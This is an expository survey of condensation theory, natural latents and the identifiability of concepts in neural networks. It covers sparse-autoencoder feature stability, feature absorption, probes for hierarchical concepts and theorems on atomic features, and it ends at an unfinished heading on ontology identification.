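A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share. In a hierarchy, all the observables share some information, while large groups share some and small groups share some. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) presents a theory called condensation, which describes models with many latents that contribute to different sets of observed variables. He proves that two such models of the same data must approximately correspond if the information they carry meets certain conditions.

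In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) uses the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, and each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of those questions. The only thing to minimize is the total amount of text fetched.

If two answers rely on the same facts, copying the facts into two notebooks wastes effort whenever someone asks both questions, so it is better to keep them in one notebook tagged for both. Tagging a notebook for an irrelevant question is also wasteful, because the clerk then fetches it unnecessarily. The most efficient arrangement therefore puts each piece of information in one place, with exactly the tags it needs. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the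 information together. After condensation, retrieving a small part is enough to answer a typical question.

In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>n</sub>, and the notebooks are latents. There is one latent *Y*<sub>S</sub> for each nonempty set *S* of variables, and it contributes to exactly the variables in *S*. Three variables therefore have seven latents, though most are usually constant and can be ignored. Each *X*<sub>i</sub> must be a function of the latents that contribute to it. A latent *Y*<sub>T</sub> lies above *Y*<sub>S</sub> if *T* contains every variable in *S* and at least one more.

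A question about a set *A* of variables requires every latent that contributes to at least one of them. The conditioned score is the total cost of those latents,

$$\chi(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \varnothing} H\big(Y_S \mid \text{all latents above } Y_S\big).$$

The score uses entropy in place of length because entropy is close to the average length of the shortest possible code (Harwood, 2026, *Condensation*). It conditions on the latents above *Y*<sub>S</sub> because anyone who needs *Y*<sub>S</sub> also needs those latents, so *Y*<sub>S</sub> can be written in terms of them. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics needn't explain differential equations if the clerk always brings the notebook on differential equations too.

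The score is at least *H*(*X*<sub>A</sub>), the joint entropy of the variables in question. The retrieved latents determine those variables, so they must contain at least that much information.

### Four clusters in two groups

Suppose the data are 36 points in the plane, in four clusters of nine. The clusters form two groups, and clusters in the same group have nearby centres. All four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals. We know which points belong to which cluster, but not the clusters' centres or shape.

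A natural choice of latents follows from this description. The shape contributes to all 36 points, each group's centre to 18, each cluster's centre to nine, and each point's random deviation only to that point. To compare this model with others, suppose that the shape carries 1.6 bits, each group centre 5 bits, each cluster centre 3 bits once its group centre is known, and each deviation 6 bits. Suppose also that any point's coordinates determine all the latents that contribute to it. The scores in bits are then as follows.

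| Model | First point | Last point | Last two points | All 36 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, groups, clusters, deviations | 15.6 | 15.6 | 21.6 | 239.6 |
| One latent that generates everything | 239.6 | 239.6 | 239.6 | 239.6 |
| Each point predicted from all earlier ones | 15.6 | 239.6 | 239.6 | 239.6 |
| Each point stored separately | 15.6 | 15.6 | 31.2 | 561.6 |

All four models give the same distribution of points, but only the first reaches the minimum score for every question. The second resembles a neural network that turns a single random vector into a complete data set. The third resembles a language model, where every point can affect all later ones.

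The assumption that one point reveals everything above it is unrealistic. A single point locates its cluster's centre only roughly and gives almost no information about whether the cluster is round or stretched. The score for one point is then higher than its entropy by the uncertainty about the latents that remains after we see the point. This is less of a problem for questions about many points, because together the points locate the centres well.

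### Perfect condensations

A condensation is perfect if χ(*A*) equals *H*(*X*<sub>A</sub>) for every set *A*. This is true exactly when two conditions hold:

- Each variable alone determines every latent that contributes to it.
- The joint probability of the latents is the product of the probabilities of each latent given those above it.

The score equals *H*(*X*<sub>A</sub>) plus two terms, neither of which can be negative. The first is the uncertainty about the relevant latents that remains once *X*<sub>A</sub> is known. The second measures any dependence among those latents that the latents above them don't account for. A perfect score requires both terms to be zero. The first condition follows from the first term when *A* is a single variable, and the second condition follows from the second term when *A* contains all the variables.

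The first condition is a nested version of redundancy, and it is just as demanding. Suppose a coin has either a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, with each bias equally likely. Demski notes that the bias is the top latent for a series of flips, since it contributes to all of them. The bias adds 1 bit to the score, and each flip then adds 0.47 bits. For 100 flips, the score is almost equal to the joint entropy, because 100 flips determine the bias. For a question about a single flip, the score is 1.47 bits, although the flip carries only 1 bit.

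Sometimes even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible. According to Demski, this happens when what two variables share depends on a third. Suppose *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent fair coin flips, and *X*<sub>3</sub> records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a latent that each determines on its own must be constant. That leaves only latents that contribute to a single variable, and in a perfect condensation these are independent of one another. All three variables would then have to be independent, which they aren't. Storing the variables separately takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2. The specially chosen grammar rules that leave no correlations between small groups of words have a similar structure.

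### A latent together with everything above it

Two perfect condensations of the same variables can still have different individual latents. Suppose every weather station in a region records whether the region is wet or dry overall, and the stations in one valley also record whether the valley is wet or dry. Alice's latent for the valley is "wet" or "dry", while Bob's is "same as the region" or "different". If all four combinations of regional and valley weather are equally likely, Bob's latent alone gives no information about Alice's. But either latent, combined with the region's weather, determines the other.

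The uniqueness theorem therefore concerns a latent together with everything above it. Let *Y* and *Z* be two perfect condensations, and let *Y*<sub>⊇S</sub> stand for *Y*<sub>S</sub> and all the latents above it. The theorem states that *Y*<sub>⊇S</sub> and *Z*<sub>⊇S</sub> determine each other for every *S*. The proof uses the same argument as for natural latents, one variable at a time:

1. Start with the set {1, 2}. Both *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> determine *Y*<sub>⊇{1,2}</sub>, so it is redundant.
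2. *X*<sub>1</sub> is a function of the *Z* latents that contribute to it, and *X*<sub>2</sub> of those that contribute to it. By the second condition, these two collections are independent given the latents they have in common, which are exactly *Z*<sub>⊇{1,2}</sub>. So *Z*<sub>⊇{1,2}</sub> mediates between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and therefore determines *Y*<sub>⊇{1,2}</sub>.
3. Now add variable 3. *Y*<sub>⊇{1,2,3}</sub> is part of *Y*<sub>⊇{1,2}</sub>, so *Z*<sub>⊇{1,2}</sub> determines it. So do the *Z* latents that contribute to *X*<sub>3</sub>. What these two collections have in common is *Z*<sub>⊇{1,2,3}</sub>, and they are independent given it, so it determines *Y*<sub>⊇{1,2,3}</sub> too.
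4. Continue until the set is complete, then exchange the roles of *Y* and *Z*.

In the cluster example, any other perfect condensation must contain the same information about the shape at the top level, about the shape and a group's centre one level down, and so on. But it might record a cluster's centre either as a position on the plane or as a distance and direction from its group's centre.

When the scores are only nearly perfect, some information may appear at a slightly different place in the other model. The approximate theorem therefore lets us compare a latent with a somewhat larger collection than the matching latent and those above it. The error is at most the uncertainty about the latent that remains once certain groups of variables are known, plus any dependence that violates the second condition.

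### How condensations contain natural latents

Any natural latent Λ gives a condensation with Λ at the top, each *X*<sub>i</sub> as its own bottom latent, and all other latents constant. The score for a set *A* is *H*(Λ) plus the entropies of the individual variables given Λ. This sum equals the joint entropy of Λ and *X*<sub>A</sub> because Λ mediates, and that joint entropy equals *H*(*X*<sub>A</sub>), the minimum score, because each variable determines Λ. If the mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, every score is within 2ε of the minimum. The agreement of two exact natural latents is therefore a special case of the theorem about perfect condensations.

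In the other direction, a perfect condensation contains a weak natural latent for any chosen set of variables, made up of all the latents that contribute to at least two of them. These latents mediate between the chosen variables, since every other latent contributes to at most one. They can also be recovered when any one of the chosen variables is left out, because each still contributes to at least one of the rest. This is the weaker redundancy condition in the version of the translation theorem for three or more observables. A nearly perfect condensation contains an approximate weak natural latent.

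The weak latent becomes an ordinary natural latent if every hidden variable that contributes to at least two of the chosen variables contributes to all of them. For the nine points of one cluster, the latent consists of the shape, the group's centre and the cluster's centre, and under the idealised assumptions any of the nine points determines all three. For the 18 points of a group, it consists of the shape, the group's centre and the centres of both clusters. This latent is only weakly natural, because a point in one cluster doesn't determine the centre of the other. The shape and the group's centre alone don't mediate between the 18 points, because points in the same cluster also share that cluster's centre.

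### The many trees of a random walk

Unlike the clusters, a random walk has no obvious hierarchy. Suppose someone starts at 0 and takes 1,023 steps, moving one unit left or right with equal probability each time. The variables are the positions after each step.

To build a hierarchy, we choose any time and make the position at that time the top latent, which contributes to all the positions. This splits the walk into an earlier and a later stretch. In each stretch, we choose a time and make the position at that time a latent that contributes to the whole stretch. We keep splitting the stretches this way until every time has been used.

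Once we know the positions at both ends of a stretch, what happens inside is independent of what happens outside. The condition on the joint probability of the latents therefore holds exactly, however we choose the cuts. Even a ten-step walk has 16,796 such trees, and this condition doesn't distinguish between them. The other condition fails for every one, because a single position doesn't determine the position at the top cut.

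Still, the trees are related. Suppose Alice's first cut is after step 512 and Bob's is after step 500. Alice's top latent has an entropy of about 5.5 bits. Knowing Bob's top latent leaves 2.8 bits of uncertainty about it, because the walk can end up in different places after the 12 steps between the cuts. Some of Bob's lower latents are more informative. If his tree also has cuts after steps 510 and 514, knowing the walk's positions at both leaves only 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's top latent.

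More generally, if Bob's two nearest cuts are equally far on either side of Alice's, the remaining uncertainty is about 3 bits when Bob's cuts are 64 steps apart and 2 bits when they are 16 apart. Going further down Bob's tree therefore determines Alice's latent more accurately, and at any level only the two nearest cuts matter. A few latents of one tree nearly determine each latent of the other, but there is no one-to-one match. The two trees contain much of the same information about the walk, but they have different moments at the top.

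### Almost perfect condensation

The requirement that a single variable reveal every latent above it excludes most realistic cases. A definition from July 2026, called almost perfect condensation, asks for less. It depends on three numbers, *m*, *k* and ε:

- At most *m* latents are not constant.
- Any set of variables that includes more than *k* of those in *S* leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about *Y*<sub>S</sub>.
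- Take any two collections of latents, each of which includes everything above its members. Given the latents they have in common, their mutual information is at most ε.

The biased coin meets this definition even though single flips score badly, because its bias is practically certain after 20 flips. A more elaborate example uses a pool of dice of a few different kinds. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. Many sums together reveal each die's kind, even though one sum reveals little about either die. The conditions can then hold if the dice don't contribute to nearly the same observations.

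A low conditioned score implies the last two conditions for the sets in question. The reverse is not true, because the definition doesn't limit the uncertainty that *k* or fewer variables can leave. The reverse would require a stronger version of the second condition that covers every set of variables whose score we want to bound.

An almost perfect condensation is *well separated* if, for any two of its latents, one contributes to more than *k* variables that the other doesn't (with an exception for latents that contribute to only one variable). If two condensations of the same data are both well separated, their latents, taken together with the latents above them, should approximately match one to one. If only one is well separated, the latents of the other should fall into groups that match the latents of the well-separated one. If neither is, each latent should still be nearly a function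 of a few latents in the other condensation, as in the random walk. These consequences follow in outline from the approximate theorem, but no full proof for this definition has been published yet.

The number *k* must meet two conditions, and they conflict when a large object has medium-sized parts. Suppose a tree fills 1,000 pixels of a picture and one of its main branches fills 200 of them. One latent describes the tree's overall outline, and another describes the details of the branch. If the outline can't be known without seeing some of the branch, then the other 800 pixels are not enough to recover it, so *k* must be at least 800. But for the latents to be well separated, the tree must have more than *k* pixels outside the branch. It has exactly 800, so *k* must also be below 800, and no value meets both conditions.

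A leaf of five pixels causes no such problem, since the outline is clear without it. If a few hundred pixels are always enough to recover the outline, *k* can be a few hundred, and the tree has far more than *k* pixels outside the leaf. The definition therefore suits hierarchies in which each level is much larger than the next.

The number of pixels is also a poor measure of how informative they are. A few hundred pixels from one corner reveal less about the outline than the same number spread across the whole tree. A variant of the definition replaces the count with a coverage rule, for example that every part of the object must lie close to an observed pixel. The matching this guarantees then depends on which rule the analyst chooses.

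Neither version provides the needed gap in size when structure exists at every scale. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each point of a grid tends to align with its neighbours. Near a critical temperature, large aligned patches contain smaller patches that point the other way, which contain smaller ones still. Physicists describe such systems by averaging over blocks of increasing size, and they can choose the blocks in different ways. Researchers do not yet know whether condensation can be used to show that two such descriptions must contain approximately the same latents.

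## Hierarchies found inside trained neural networks

When a trained language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. The latents aren't named, so researchers have to infer the model's concepts from these numbers. This is a second recovery problem, on top of recovering the hierarchy from the data. Even if the data determine a hierarchy, the network may have learned something else that predicts equally well. If it has learned that hierarchy, its activations may still support several interpretations, just as the four test scores could be explained either by verbal and numerical ability or by a rotated pair of traits.

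With synthetic grammars, researchers know the true hierarchy and can check whether a network's hidden layers match it. They don't know the true hierarchy for ordinary text and photographs, so they have to rely on weaker evidence. They can check whether repeated analyses of one network agree, or look for a hierarchy they already have in mind and see whether removing it changes the network's output.

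### Reading concepts with sparse autoencoders

A single activation usually responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the activations for a text are roughly the sum of the directions of the few concepts present. Under this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, a network can represent far more concepts than it has activations, as long as only a few are present at once.

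A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as

$$\hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

The columns of *D* are the learned directions, called features, and together they form a dictionary. Training minimises the squared error between *x* and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for using many features. A popular variant, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*. Analysts name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

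Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Because features have no natural order, they paired the two sets one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for the directions the encoder reads and those the decoder writes, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

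The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters embedded in longer words, often in foreign-language text. So a single run can miss concepts that another run finds.

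These percentages depend on the method. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and rose with longer training. It was higher for older autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than for TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported overlaps above 90% with smaller dictionaries. A shared seed can also make features look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection. Other researchers had aligned features across layers using that collection.

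Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective. If that's right, the two dictionaries may not be equally good, and a better optimiser might find the same one every time. This would be a less serious problem than non-identifiability, which no optimiser could fix.

### A fixed dictionary with ambiguous readings

Non-identifiability in the strict sense can arise too, even when every run finds the same dictionary. Take four features in three dimensions:

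- a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0),
- c = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and d = (0.5, 0.5, −0.71).

The activations (1, 1, 0) equal both a + b and c + d. Each sum uses two features, so the activations don't determine which pair of concepts is present. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

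A classical condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse *z* and some small δ. In the example, a + b − c − d is zero although its coefficients aren't, so no δ below 1 works. Checking every combination of features in a large dictionary is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that come from pairs of observed inputs, and prove that this is enough to make the readings nearly unique for the data in question. Reconstruction must also be accurate, and features must occur in varied enough combinations that no two always appear together.

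They report that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy the isometry condition. Their modified autoencoders, which allow negative coefficients among other changes, reconstructed better than standard TopK autoencoders and agreed more between runs. Their definition of identifiability requires only that runs agree with one another. Disagreement would show that at least one run is wrong about the network's concepts, but runs could also agree because they all make the same mistake.

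### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Besides the seed, an analyst has to choose the number of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). They tested whether autoencoders with more features come closer to such a set, using eight with 768 to 98,304 features on a layer of GPT-2 Small and two on Gemma 2 2B.

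Leask and colleagues' stitching experiment adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the feature overlaps with information already in the smaller dictionary, which is then counted twice. In GPT-2, features whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and closer matches tended to harm it. They first added the new features one by one, then swapped groups of overlapping features for their counterparts. Both steps improved the reconstruction on average as the dictionary grew from 768 to 12,288 features, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

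The features of the larger dictionaries weren't atomic either. Some resembled several features of the smaller dictionary. The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no feature for "blue".

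To split such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It decomposed a feature for "Einstein" into parts that they interpreted as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such parts resembled the features of smaller dictionaries. This shows that the directions can be decomposed sparsely, but not that the network computes with the parts. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

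### Feature absorption

Hierarchies cause a particular problem for sparse autoencoders. Suppose the activations for a text about dogs are the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct these activations. If it replaces the "dog" direction with the sum of the two, it can reconstruct them just as perfectly with one active feature, so any penalty on the number of active features favours this solution. The apparent "animal" feature then does not activate on texts about dogs, and actually represents "animal except dog". Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption. They found, for example, that a feature for words starting with S did not activate on particular words that start with S.

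A related failure is for a whole family of specific features to collapse into one general direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, and derive when the sparsity cost favours it. In their model, each child feature is a parent direction *v* of length 1 plus α times a direction of its own, and all these directions are perpendicular. If *k* children are active, there are two simple ways to describe the activations:

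- Use the *k* child features. The error is zero and the sparsity cost is λ*k*, where λ is the penalty for each active feature.
- Use only the parent, with strength *k*. The sparsity cost is λ, but the children's own parts are lost, which gives a squared error of α<sup>2</sup>*k*.

The parent alone is cheaper when λ is above

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.375 with three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows. With a single active child, the parent alone is never better, so the formula doesn't cover the dog example, where one active child is enough.

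Zhang and colleagues simulated 30 combinations of family size and α, and the penalty at which the parent became the better description was within about 5% of the formula's prediction in every case. The simulation compares the same two descriptions as the formula, so it mainly checks the calculation. Trained TopK autoencoders are a harder test, and they switched between the two descriptions within one step of the predicted number of active features in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with 16 children, the dictionary kept a parent direction alongside directions for individual children.

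Zhang and colleagues also studied Pythia-160m with word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They measured how much closer the dictionary came to a family's parent direction than to its children's directions. In families set aside for testing, the rank correlation between this measure and their stand-in for the threshold, controlling for family size, was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of words didn't reproduce this correlation. However, the researchers developed this measure after their preregistered measure turned out to depend mostly on family size, and they didn't match the random groups for word frequency.

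Training may not reach the dictionary with the lowest loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic activations with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In some settings, half or all of the features belonged to parent–child pairs, in which the child never occurred without its parent. None of the autoencoders recovered all 256 features, and none contained a direction that met his criterion for merging two features. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure gave the same result.

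The autoencoders still produced nearly perfect reconstructions by activating 12 to 28 times as many features as the true description needed. Most of these features had directions that did not closely match any true feature. As with stacked generative models, a good fit did not show that the model had found the right latents. Plascencia used a basic design that penalized the total strength of the active features instead of setting a hard limit on their number, so the result may not apply to TopK autoencoders.

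### Looking for a known hierarchy

A network can contain hierarchical information even if its features are unstable. A more direct test starts with a hierarchy that the analyst already knows. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four language models in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For the context "Tokyo is part of", they approximated the model's computation by a linear map from its representation of "Tokyo" at one layer to its representation of "Japan" at a later layer. Inverting this map gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space where the model represents cities.

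Sakata and colleagues tested the method on branches they had left out when fitting the maps. For example, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then used them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 75% of cases across the five domains, compared with 55% for a standard linear classifier. When the researchers shuffled the parent labels in the test data, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models.

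They then changed the activations. For example, subtracting "part of France" from the representation of "Paris" and adding "part of Germany" should make the model rank Germany above France. Such edits succeeded 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size.

Some edits also affected higher levels. After Sakata and colleagues changed the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Of the edits that should have changed all three levels, 30% changed the country, 56% the region and 63% the continent. The region and continent changed more often than the country, which was the level edited, so the model isn't simply looking up the new country and following a stored tree upwards.

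Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for hierarchy inside language models as they reasoned. They gave the models small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two nodes. Because the numbering was random, the models had to get the hierarchy from the prompt rather than from memory. The researchers reduced the activations for each node in the answer to the ten directions with the most variation, then fitted a linear map to five dimensions so that straight-line distances between nodes matched the number of edges between them. Another linear direction predicted each node's depth.

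The fit was better for problems that the model solved correctly. Distance probes trained on trees with one or two levels still worked well on trees with three or four, but depth probes did not, with correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3.

Ablation means removing part of a model's activations to test whether the model depends on it. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, removing the six dimensions found by the probes lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions along which the activations varied most over the whole chain of reasoning. Dawes and colleagues repeated the test on school mathematics problems, using another language model to infer which reasoning steps depended on which. Removing the distance dimensions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random dimensions. It lowered a chat model's accuracy by 33.8 points,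 compared with 6.2 for random dimensions. Results were mixed on a separate task about common ancestors, because the removal also corrected some wrong answers.

These experiments are good evidence that the models represent hierarchical relations and sometimes use them. But the analyst supplied the hierarchy, so the experiments don't show that it is the only one in the activations. The same representations of cities might support accurate probes for groupings by country, language and climate. The results with shuffled labels show that not every grouping would work, but several sensible ones still might.

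### Reducing uniqueness to two sets

Recovering concepts uniquely from activations requires assumptions about how the concepts produce them. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat the activations as observed variables and the concepts as latent variables, which makes concept extraction an ordinary identifiability problem. One of their examples has two possible observations, *u* and *v*, each with probability 1/2. In one model, concept *a* has probability 3/4 and produces *u* two thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, while concept *b* always produces *v*. In another, concepts *c* and *d* are equally likely, *c* always produces *u*, and *d* always produces *v*. Both models fit the observations equally well, but given *v*, concepts *a* and *b* are equally likely in the first model, while *d* is certain in the second.

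Their main theorem is that a recoding of the concepts is a real ambiguity only if it turns an allowed distribution of concepts into another allowed distribution and also turns an allowed way of producing activations into another allowed way. In independent component analysis, for example, linear mixing allows any invertible linear recoding, but independent non-Gaussian sources allow only changes of order, scale and sign.

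The theorem assumes that every allowed way of producing activations is a one-to-one function followed by the same noise process, and that this noise never turns two different distributions into the same one. Adding noise of one fixed kind can meet this condition, but the example with *u* and *v* fails it. Squires and Ravikumar show that several known theorems follow from theirs, including results on dictionary learning and mixtures, and the framework shortens such proofs. An analyst can't use it to determine which concept distributions and noise processes are realistic for a trained network, and the guarantee depends entirely on that choice.

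### Causal minimality

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves uniqueness for a different kind of hierarchy, in which the parts determine the high-level concept. For example, an image contains a bicycle if wheels, frame and handlebars are arranged in the right way. Given that there is a bicycle, the positions of these parts depend on one another, whereas in a latent tree they would be independent. These are called selection models because the whole selects which combinations of parts can occur.

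The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The image contains all the information in the concepts at every level, together with the remaining noise.
- The probability densities are smooth.
- Changing a whole affects the distribution of its parts in sufficiently varied ways.
- For every part, there is a group of wholes that have only this part in common.

The last assumption is the paper's version of causal minimality, the principle that the true model is the simplest one that explains the data. For example, if knights and horses always appear together, a model will learn them as one concept.

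The theorem covers any other model that produces the same images, meets the first two assumptions and gives each whole no more parts than the true model does. The concepts in such a model match the true ones individually at every level, up to a one-to-one change of scale. This guarantee is stronger than that of the 2023 theorem on nonlinear hierarchies, under which the numbers within each latent vector could stay mixed. The proof starts from the text that accompanies each image. If one word affects size and colour and another affects colour and shape, colour can be isolated as the concept they share. The recovered top level is then used in the same way to recover the level below.

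Kong and colleagues experimented on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. They trained TopK autoencoders at an early, a middle and a late step of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then connected the learned features using a standard algorithm for causal graphs. An early feature covered a cat's whole face, a middle one the centre of the face, and a late one the eyes. Switching off the strongest early feature changed the image much more than switching off the strongest late one. Steering the features also removed nudity from generated images more reliably than most competing methods.

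This makes the features useful, but it's weak evidence for the assumptions. Nobody knows the true concepts in Stable Diffusion, so the features can't be checked against them. The order of the levels comes from the choice of steps, and early steps would affect more of the image under almost any account. The graph also changed with the number of active features. Too many made it dense and hard to interpret, and too few left the cat's face unexplained, so the analyst had to choose a number in between.

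*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for discrete choices in written reasoning, such as which operation to apply next. Its synthetic experiments test whether models can recombine known operations in new problems, an ability that follows from having learned the operations separately. The experiments do not compare latents directly.

### Atomic features

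*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, so a network's representation of any text *x* is *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*). The columns of *A* are the directions of *M* atomic features, and *z*(*x*) gives the features' activations, with at most *K* features active at once. The paper also assumes that no combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to cancelling out, which excludes cases like a + b = c + d.

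Their uniqueness theorem also requires richness, which means that every set of *K* features occurs together, with strengths that vary enough. Any dictionary with the same *M* and *K* that describes every text exactly must then contain the same features, though perhaps in a different order. No exact dictionary can use fewer than *K* active features, and any exact dictionary with fewer than *M* features must sometimes use at least 2*K*.

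The dictionary of coloured shapes doesn't contradict this, because red and blue never occur together in that world, so it isn't rich. A hierarchy isn't rich either, because "dog" never occurs without "animal", so Peng and colleagues need a separate theorem for it. That theorem covers families of one parent and two children, and guarantees only that a good enough dictionary shows when each feature is active. It doesn't fix the children's directions, because increasing the parent's strength can make up for subtracting some of the parent's direction from a child's.

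Absorption does the opposite, adding some of the parent's direction to the child's and lowering the parent's strength. The theorem excludes this by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. If "dog" has strength 2 and "animal" has strength 1 in some text, the absorbed version would need "animal" to have strength −1, which these autoencoders don't allow. If the two strengths were always equal, absorption would fit perfectly and use fewer active features. So the conclusion depends on this assumption, which one would have to check in each network.

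Real dictionaries are much smaller than *M*. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of *m* features with close to the lowest possible error still recovers every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atomic features beyond the *m* most common. The proof assumes that every text has exactly *K* active features and that the dictionary uses the same *K*. The guarantee is numerically weak. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>2</sup>, a dictionary of 131,072 features is guaranteed to recover only about 360 atomic features, up to a constant factor. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

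The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The overlap for principal components, which depend heavily on the data, never exceeded 15%.

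The theory also predicts that general features lost to more specific ones will return once the dictionary is large enough for both. The table shows how often the best feature for words starting with "a" was active on words with particular first letters.

| Features in dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

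In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had taken over most of the missing words. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest one. At least here, too strict a limit on active features, not the network itself, caused the loss of the general feature.

These results are evidence against the view that features merely become narrower as dictionaries grow. They are harder to compare with the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because the networks and matching rules differ. They also don't test the assumptions directly, since many features could persist even if the representation were only roughly a sparse sum or some concepts had no single direction. The unmatched 30% could be mixtures of atomic features, as Peng and colleagues suggest, or a sign that part of the representation has no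 atomic features.

### Do different networks learn the same features?

If the structure of the world determined the best concepts, separately trained networks might converge on them. The platonic representation hypothesis holds that this is happening as networks grow. Peng and colleagues cite several studies in which different models' representations have become more alike, and suggest that larger models may be learning more of one common set of atomic features.

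They looked for such a set by comparing how strongly each feature in the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries responded to the same texts. About 11,000 pairs of features had a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had at least 0.5. The matches included specific concepts such as trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant.

That is about 8% of the features at the stricter cutoff and 21% at the looser one. The unmatched features could reflect real differences between the networks or come from the autoencoders, since two autoencoder runs on a single network can also differ considerably. Both networks learned from text that people wrote, so the matches may come from similarities in their training data. The theorem about natural latents would guarantee a translation between two networks' latents, but it requires each latent to account for the dependence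 among the observables, which a correlation between features doesn't establish.

Networks can also contain similar information and use it differently. For organisms, Sakata and colleagues' method found the right parent 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B. Edits along the directions it found changed the prediction as intended in 65% of cases in the Llama model, but in only 12% in the Qwen model. Either the method missed the directions that Qwen3 14B relies on, or the two models represent much the same hierarchy and only the Llama model makes much use of it in this form.

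## What uniqueness would do for ontology identification

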